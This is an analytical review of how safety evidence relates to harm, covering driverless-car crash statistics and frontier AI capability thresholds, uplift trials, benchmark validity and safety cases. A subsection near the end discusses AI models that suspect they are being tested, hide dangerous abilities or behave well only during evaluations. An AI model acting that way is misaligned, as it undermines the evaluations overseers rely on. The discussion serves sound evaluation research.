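*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis of records from 2014 to 2016 in which 23% of crashes involved a disengagement, but only 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. Many of the takeovers may have prevented a crash, so the low second figure doesn't show that they were unimportant. Developers can estimate how many did by simulating what the car would have done on its own. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five manual takeovers prevented a collision. *Initial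 Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a study's estimate that a collision was imminent in 68% of disengagements. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to convert a disengagement rate into a crash rate with confidence.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, and warn that using it as one encourages companies to improve the rate instead of safety. They still value individual takeovers, because each near miss can reveal a fault before it hurts someone. To use takeover totals in a safety argument, a developer would also have to show how the safety drivers' ability to supervise changed as the software improved.

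### Hard braking

Connected cars record hard braking far more often than the police record crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) found that stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, after accounting for road type, traffic speeds, slope and nearby ramps. The study used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce.

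The study compared places, so it is good evidence for deciding which roads need attention but much weaker evidence for comparing cars or software versions. A new version might brake hard more often because it detects hazards late, or because it is more cautious around people near the kerb. Hard braking would increase in both cases, but late detection would probably cause more crashes and greater caution fewer.

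### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Time to collision is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Traffic engineers call an encounter a conflict if this time, or a similar measure, falls below a chosen threshold.

The simplest way to predict crashes from conflicts is to assume a fixed ratio between them. Extreme value theory instead estimates the ratio from how close the conflicts came to a crash. It is based on the idea, described in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024), that conflicts and collisions lie on one spectrum, with collisions at the extreme end. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of rare floods from ordinary high water.

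Of the two common methods, block maxima divides a recording into equal periods and fits a curve to the closest encounter in each. Peaks over threshold uses every conflict beyond the threshold and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which gives:

Pr(crash, given a conflict) = (1 + ξ × d ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

- d is the threshold for a conflict, in seconds.
- σ describes how far below the threshold the conflicts are spread.
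- ξ describes how quickly very close encounters become rare. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−d/σ). If ξ is sufficiently negative, the curve ends before a crash and the probability is 0.

Multiplying this probability by the number of conflicts in a year gives the expected number of crashes. Suppose cameras at a junction record 50 conflicts below 1.5 seconds in 100 hours, and the best fit has σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1. About one conflict in 1,000 would then be a crash, or about four crashes a year. With the same σ, the expected number would be zero if ξ is −0.2 and about 30 a year if ξ is 0. Fifty conflicts are too few to distinguish these values of ξ, because its standard error is about 0.13.

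The method's main attraction is that it needs no crash records. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the method predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression did. But it assumes that behaviour is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states explicitly.

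It is doubtful that a machine-learning system's near misses predict its worst accidents. Suppose a car brakes well for everyone it detects but fails to detect a few wheelchair users. Most of its near misses would involve people it detected but braked for slightly late. Its worst crashes would involve people it failed to detect, and a curve fitted to the near misses would not predict them.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

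Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for crashes to serve as direct evidence. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares these miles with human driving on similar roads, excluding freeways:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
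|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from the published reductions, and the intervals from those counts. The intervals assume the human rate is exact, so they leave out uncertainty about how many human drivers' crashes go unreported. The comparison includes every crash in which another road user or object touched a moving or waiting Waymo car, regardless of fault, but excludes crashes in which the Waymo car was properly parked.

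Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result independently. The three researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Over the 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The cars ran into the vehicle in front twice, about a tenth as often per mile as human drivers did.

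Estimates for single types of crash need more driving data to become precise. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, for a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is consistent with anything from a large improvement to a serious problem. Waymo's longer record has nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) already showed a 91% reduction in airbag crashes between vehicles at junctions after 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 76% to 98%. It found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse.

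Waymo's early injury crashes were an accurate guide to its later record. An earlier company study, which Jang summarises, had found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles. Injury crashes predicted serious crashes less accurately. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious crashes, but it had three. Part of the difference may arise because Waymo reports any alleged injury. The human ratio overestimated serious crashes here, but it could underestimate them for a system that crashed rarely and at high speed.

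### The choice of human benchmark

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and the same adjustment would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. In Phoenix, adjusting for unreported crashes makes the two benchmarks almost identical.

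Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below Waymo's own benchmark but only 64% below the adjusted benchmark of 1.87. Waymo's benchmark is more suitable if its cars spend their time on the more dangerous streets. By either benchmark, the cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

All these benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. The new United Nations regulation sets a stricter standard, a competent human driver. Teoh and colleagues note that a driverless fleet isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. Waymo compares its software in simulation with a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

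*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest human-driven models, so the better safety equipment in newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of serious crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These percentages measure how often a crash causes injury, not how often cars crash. Waymo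 points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

### Deaths

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not publish a separate one. At the rate Teoh and colleagues report, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's total is three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless other fatal crashes are still awaiting a police report. If all three were fatal, the chance of three or fewer at the human rate would be 15%, which is weak evidence of improvement. If none were fatal, the chance of having none at the human rate would be about 0.2%.

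Even that calculation may be too favourable to Waymo, because the human rate includes faster roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

Counting deaths also requires deciding what counts as involvement. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and that he died. Under Waymo's counting rules this would be a fatal crash, although another driver hit the man first. Human benchmarks also include such cases, so excluding them from only one side would bias the comparison.

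Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths of the kinds human drivers cause, but the simulation can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

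### Whether test results predicted the crash rates

Waymo tests each new software version against acceptance criteria before release and describes its crash record as a later check on that process. It does not publish each version's test results alongside that version's crash rate, and no other developer appears to have published such a comparison. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence that its process as a whole works, but it doesn't show which measures predicted safety or whether any of them would work for another developer.

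The closest published material is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles, mostly with safety drivers. It lists every contact with another road user, and the contacts that simulation predicted would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over. Waymo could have compared these predictions with its later driverless record, but the 2020 paper was too early for that because Waymo drove only about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year.

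A full comparison between versions would be difficult even with complete data. At Waymo's current rate, a version that drove 10 million miles would have about seven injury crashes, and a count of seven is compatible with a true average of about three to 14, so only large differences could be detected. Developers could use more frequent events, such as minor contacts, but would then have to show that these events predict injuries.

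### Delays and changes in field evidence

Crash records become available only after people have been exposed to the risk. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. The fleet's average injury rate did not reveal this fault.

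Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. US regulators originally required operators to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 they raised the threshold for minor damage. The number of reports could fall after that date even if the cars became no safer. Comparisons between companies are also limited, because few operators publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, but had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

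Software changes weaken the record further. Waymo combines all its software versions in the main results because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. About 100 million of its 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions account for much of the total, but a new fault could still go unnoticed in the combined rate. If the next version doubled the injury crash rate over its first 10 million miles, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles.

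## Capability thresholds and behaviour tests for general-purpose AI

Crash records eventually show how often driverless taxis hurt people, but developers of general-purpose AI models have no comparable record for the harms that worry them most, such as terrorists using a model to help make a biological weapon. Some of these harms have never happened, and after a cyberattack it is hard to tell how much a model contributed. Developers therefore use capability tests as a proxy for how much harm people could cause with a model, and behaviour tests as a proxy for how it will behave in use.

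### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

A capability threshold might require stronger safeguards once a model can substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests whether a model has reached that level. If it has, the developer must strengthen safeguards before release, such as by protecting the model better against theft and blocking certain requests.

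Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds take the place of the risk acceptance criteria used in other industries, but capture the possibility of harm without accounting for how likely or severe it would be. They also often leave out context, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how good their targets' defences are. Without that information, a developer can't show how strong the safeguards need to be. For example, a filter that stops nine in ten harmful requests may be enough if only a handful of people try to misuse the system, but much too weak if thousands do.

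A risk threshold would directly state the limit on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with limits on training computation and on model capabilities, which are further from harm but easier to measure. The amount of computation used in training is known early, and the EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter, with extra duties for models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations. Capabilities are a better guide to risk but take more work to test. Risk estimates would be the best guide in principle, but they are still highly unreliable.

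Many developers ask instead how much a model adds to existing risk. This resembles the railway rule GAMAB, except that developers choose different baselines: an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise gradually without being noticed. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before, seven releases can nearly double the risk even though each meets the criterion.

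### The links between ability and harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out what lies between a model's ability and the harm from deliberate attacks. Expected harm in a year is:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Analysts estimate each factor twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with the model. Researchers often call the model's contribution "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the term implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

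These invented figures show how the factors combine:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $32.4 million |

Expected harm more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. A test of the model's technical skill is mainly evidence about the chance of success, so it could miss most of this increase. If safeguards prevented 80% of the increase, expected harm would be about $14.5 million a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on a limit that has to be set separately from the calculation.

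An attack has several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose there are five steps, and attackers who reach a step complete it half the time. About 3.1% of attempts then succeed. A model that raises the completion rate for one step to 75% brings the total to 4.7%, while a model that raises the rate for every step to 60% brings it to 7.8%. A benchmark that covered only that one step would wrongly rank the first model as more dangerous.

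Little data exists on harm directly linked to AI, so these estimates are hard to check. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are still useful because they can be shown to be wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures barely change, they can look for the mistake, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

### How experts interpret a benchmark score

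Someone still has to convert a score into one of these factors. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to do this for creating and deploying malware, one step of an attack on a large company. The scores came from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

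The experts considered five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated how often a criminal group with that model would succeed at the step. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% success rate without a model. The experts estimated 30% to 35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Models have improved greatly since, so the higher estimates now matter more, but they are also less certain.

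Seven experts completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The experts discussed the puzzles in two groups, which reached very different conclusions. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team 42 minutes, the final estimates averaged about 42% in the first group and 28% in the second. Measured as the increase over the 25% baseline, the first group's estimate of the help was about six times the second's.

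The more worried experts reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The others thought that puzzles are tidy and self-contained, whereas a real operation involves many connected problems. More puzzles would not settle this, because the experts disagreed about what the score means for an attack, not about the score itself. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests closer to the real activity.

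The estimates also assume that the criminals can use the model freely. The chance of getting past its safeguards is a separate factor, which the experts did not estimate.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack and all four factors. They calculated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine. No single factor explained the increase. Nine human experts provided estimates for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts provided estimates on a larger scale. The simulated experts agreed closely with the human ones about probabilities, but often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and expressed less uncertainty.

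Agreement between the simulation and human experts shows only that the simulation reproduces human opinion, which may be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method is more useful for finding which link experts disagree about, because a trial would help most there.

### Trials of how much models help people

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result did not show whether such a model would enable a beginner to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

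Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading models with their safety classifiers switched off (77 people). The participants worked by themselves for eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to virology. Four people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without them.

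So few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, so this result doesn't show that the models were no help. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion at 21 of 22 steps.

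A safety argument depends on the upper end of that interval. If the risk limit allowed the chance of success to rise by at most half, the trial could not show that the models stayed within it. The pooled analysis was also unplanned. Hong and colleagues added it because there were too few successes for the planned comparisons to detect much.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on work done on a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models did better than experts without them.

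The study's results are less reliable because participants knew whether they had a model and a few found some of the questions online. The ratio of 4.16 can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.4, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Still, the contrast is large, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A benchmark of written questions would therefore be a better proxy for the screen-based parts of a project than for the whole project.

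The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate what novices achieve with it today, though they may do better once they learn to use it well. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants about safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. A developer who wants to claim that safeguards greatly reduce risk needs evidence that the safeguards stop determined people.

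Earlier trials were mostly smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies with eight and ten participants, neither of which could have detected a moderate effect. It also lists a trial in which uplift was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to place Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. That threshold decision drew on measurements of people using the model as well as on the model's own scores.

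Even a precise figure for uplift would not establish how much the risk increases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. A fivefold effect would double the risk if a quarter of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. The forecasters' estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows how much uplift and the increase in risk can differ.

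Both 2026 studies tested novices with models from 2025, so they can't rule out a large effect from current models or a different effect on people with scientific training.

### Risk criteria in company policies and the EU Code

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and several companies measured risk relative to their competitors.

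The scores involve judgement and cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the risk-modelling method described above, so they probably give more weight to explicit risk estimates than other assessors would. But the finding about tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring. An outsider can't check whether a company kept risk "acceptable" if the company never defined the word. This now has legal consequences, because a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

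According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must apply risk acceptance criteria, include a safety margin and justify going ahead with a release. They must also express risk in a form such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The Code's example of a quantitative estimate gives the probability as "X-Y%" and the damage as "X-Y EUR", which shows the format but doesn't set a limit. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator decides how often catastrophic failures may occur.

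The safety margin has to allow for weak testing, for improvements after the test and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can score 80% on a test. If testers may underestimate its ability by 15 points, and better tools could add 10 points before the next test, the developer should act once the model scores 55%. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit such margins.

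### Thresholds as practical triggers

Despite these gaps, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Companies can test abilities before release and act quickly on the results, whereas risk estimates may be wrong by a large factor. A firm risk limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to define risk thresholds first, use risk models to work out which abilities would push risk above them, and set the capability thresholds accordingly.

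Working from a common risk limit also makes thresholds for different dangers comparable. Without a common limit, a company could unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, because choosing it means weighing harms to the public against benefits.

The case for capability thresholds is convincing when they are used to trigger precautions. A trigger needs only a rough relationship between ability and danger, with a generous margin, because a false alarm causes some expense and delay. The case is much weaker for concluding that a model below the threshold poses acceptable risk. That requires an upper bound on the harm such models could cause, and neither the expert estimates nor the trials provide one. A model below every threshold could still be dangerous if many people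 misused it or if a combination of modest abilities made an attack possible.

### What behaviour tests measure

A model can also cause harm that its user did not intend, such as by deleting files or misleading the user. To estimate this risk, developers put models in test situations and count how often they misbehave. The count is useful only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its name says it measures. A test of "honesty" that asks factual questions may mostly measure knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the answer and a model that hides it both score badly.

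*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread weaknesses in what they set out to measure, the tasks they used and how they scored results. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The researchers combined each model's results on ordinary tests into a single ability score, then correlated these scores with safety scores across many models. Many safety benchmarks tracked ability closely, so a developer could report progress on safety by training a larger model. General quality confounds comparisons of detectors in the same way.

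Such a benchmark may still be worth using, because if a more able model gives wrong medical advice less often, safety has improved. But a developer can't tell from the score whether a safety measure worked without comparing models of similar ability, as Taori and colleagues did for image classifiers using a measure called effective robustness.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to protect ecological validity by testing under conditions that resemble actual use. They point out that risk also depends on the software around the model, the hardware and the company's decisions. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as any of these change, so they propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and let it lapse when one of them no longer holds.

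Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use. For example, they could take past requests, remove personal details, and compare how the old and new models respond. On a long task, however, the record contains only the consequences of the old model's actions, a limit it shares with recordings of driving. Very rare misbehaviour would also be missing from any sample of moderate size. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies disclose little data about use and that collecting more raises privacy problems, so outsiders can seldom build such tests.

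### Models that suspect a test

A language model, unlike a pedestrian detector, may respond differently because it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues list hiding dangerous abilities among the ways an advanced model could undermine risk management. To behave well only during tests, a model would have to detect them, and some models have produced text during tests that raised the suspicion of being tested.

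A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from behaviour tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios and suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the remaining 4% show what it does when it suspects nothing. The overall rate of 3% is compatible with a rate of 3% in those scenarios, if suspicion makes no difference, or 75%, if all the misbehaviour occurred there.

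The developer could report the unsuspecting cases separately, but a test of 1,000 scenarios would contain only 40. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of bad behaviour in such cases is below about 7%. The 40 might also be unusual in other ways, perhaps by involving simpler tasks.

This does not show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. It may suspect a test and behave the same way, and it may also suspect a test during real work. Researchers could check whether suspicion changes its behaviour by making the same scenarios more or less realistic and comparing the results. Until a developer has shown that suspicion makes little difference, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. A larger test of the same kind would not solve the problem, because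 it would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of behaviour with and without suspicion.

### Two models with similar scores

Two models with the same benchmark score can differ in how much they help people. Ziosi and colleagues point out that real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to measure, and that complex, interactive settings are difficult to reproduce in tests.

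Two models could have the same score on an index that combines many biology benchmarks, yet in a trial with people, one could double the rate at which novices succeed at a laboratory task while the other raises it by a tenth.

A capability threshold on the index would require the same safeguards for both models, even though one helps far more than the other. A developer could reduce this risk by testing tasks close to the feared misuse and checking the thresholds against new human trials when models change substantially.

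### Safety cases and established practice

Some AI companies now plan to use safety cases as well as thresholds. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the safety cases proposed for frontier models have departed too far from those used in the industries that developed the method. Most focus on the decision to release a model and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found no dangerous ability or behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they base their safety cases on engineering decisions made throughout development.

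Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template because it offers evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. An assurance claim point is meant to mark this kind of step from evidence to claim. For a capability test, the missing argument would have to cover the number of attackers, their chance of success and the other links between capability and harm.

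Under one proposal, developers would first identify hazards and then record how they reduced each one, from the choice of training data to the model's withdrawal from service. A named person or organisation would then decide whether to accept any remaining risk. The proposal's sample argument covers models that conceal their aims and models that help people make weapons of mass destruction.

Such a record would give outsiders much more to examine than a table of scores, and it could reveal dangers that no benchmark covers. However, it would mainly support a claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, rather than a claim that risk is below a limit. The sample argument mainly claims that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", without specifying a tolerable probability. Feakins and colleagues consider setting specific safety requirements one of the hardest problems for advanced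 AI, because the field has no established standards from which to derive them.

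## Arguing safety when correlation cannot be shown

Developers often can't measure how a test score relates to harm before they release a system. The harm may be too rare, or there may be no earlier version with a record of use. Safety engineers then have to argue for the link between score and risk instead of measuring it, or redesign the system so that the safety argument depends less on the score.

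### Confidence arguments

A safety argument can look convincing but depend on a badly run test, such as one that used the wrong version of the software or missed part of the requirement. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes writing two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the design controls them. A confidence argument, attached to the safety argument at each assurance claim point, gives the reasons to believe that step. When engineers mix the two, they tend to add material "just in case", and gaps become hard to see.

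The confidence argument must give reasons to believe each step, identify what the developers don't know, and show that the remaining gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps "assurance deficits" and recommend asking what the missing evidence would probably show. Suppose a pedestrian detector's test set has no wheelchair users. If similar detectors often miss them, a test that included them would probably count against the safety claim, so the team should run it.

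The hardest part is showing that the remaining gaps don't matter, because developers would need to know how much each gap could change the risk, which they couldn't measure. A confidence argument can therefore make clear that nobody has shown a correlation, but it can't substitute for showing one.

Developers also usually write the argument about their own product. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists weaknesses of current practice, including confirmation bias, assurance added after the design is finished, and safety cases treated as paperwork. Hawkins proposes looking for ways in which the system may not be safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) do this with "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate, and suggest building a counter-case against the claim. This gives better protection than listing reasons to believe the claim,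 but reviewers can raise only the doubts they think of.

### Dow's four levels of uncertainty

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd grade the doubts in an argument on a scale taken from Dow (2012):

| Level | What is uncertain | How engineers can express it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random variation in the world | Variance |
| 2 | How close an estimate is to the true value | Confidence interval |
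| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant to the claim | Subjective probabilities |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands how the system and its surroundings work | Ranking by judgement |

They also rate the uncertainty at each level on a scale from certainty, through mild and severe uncertainty, to ignorance. An argument deserves high confidence only if uncertainty is mild or absent at all four levels.

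Burton and Herd apply the scale to a pedestrian detector. At level 4, nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. At level 3, the properties the team measures may not reflect the weaknesses that lead to accidents.

A narrow confidence interval solves neither problem. Suppose the team measures robustness to camera noise and finds that the detector copes with it in 98% of 100,000 independent pictures. The 95% interval is about ±0.1 percentage points, and a million pictures would narrow it to about ±0.03. But if most serious misses involve people stepping out from behind parked cars, the team still knows almost nothing about the risk. More pictures of the same kind reduce uncertainty at level 2 but not at level 3.

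A better check is to ask how much more likely a safe detector is to get this score than an unsafe one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend measures of this type, such as the logarithm of:

Pr(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ Pr(evidence, if the claim is false)

If 98% of safe detectors and 90% of unsafe ones would pass the noise test, the likelihood ratio is only 1.09, so a pass is very weak evidence that a detector is safe. Estimating the 90% requires data on unsafe detectors or an expert's guess. Dow's levels help engineers locate this kind of doubt but don't measure it, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it is mild or severe.

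### Combining different kinds of evidence

Developers can also look for evidence with different weaknesses, so that one source covers what another misses. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for two independent sources that support the same claim, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

doubt in the claim = doubt after source 1 × doubt after source 2

In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

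The gain from combining tests and analysis depends on their independence. If the analysis only resolves doubts that the tests have already resolved, confidence stays at 95%, which leaves 5% doubt instead of the 0.5% expected under independence. For two weak sources at 49% each, the formula for independent sources gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

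Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the combined confidence by their confidence that the sources are independent. With 90% confidence in independence, 99.5% falls to 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which makes little sense, because overlapping evidence doesn't weaken the test results. If confidence stays at 95% when the sources overlap, the result should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

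Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples shows how a shared specification can weaken test evidence. Developers use one specification to write a program and to build the checker for its test results. Incorrect software passes 5% of the time if the checker is sound and 30% of the time if it is faulty. If faults in the program and the checker were unrelated, incorrect software would pass about 6% of the time. But a mistake in the specification tends to cause faults in both, which raises the figure to about 14%. Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, which their stated inputs can't produce because the rate can't exceed the 30% for a faulty checker. They invented the inputs, so only the direction of the effect matters.

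In machine learning, a labelling guide can serve as the specification. If it limits the pedestrian label to people who are standing, the model learns to ignore someone sitting on the kerb, and the test counts this as correct. Recall, robustness and calibration calculated from those labels will not reveal the fault. Testing a second model trained on the same labels would add little. Evidence from a different source, such as a radar recording or a staged test with a seated dummy, would be much more useful.

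### Narrowing the domain, simplifying the task and adding checks

Developers can also change the system so that the safety argument depends less on its score. Burton and Herd suggest restricting where the system operates, giving it an easier task, and adding checks that catch its errors during use.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a car may have one hazardous failure per million km, and every missed pedestrian counts as one unless something else catches the error:

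| Design | Permitted misses | Independent encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| City streets, ten people per km | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Private road, one person per 10 km | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Private road, with a radar check that catches 95% of misses | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |

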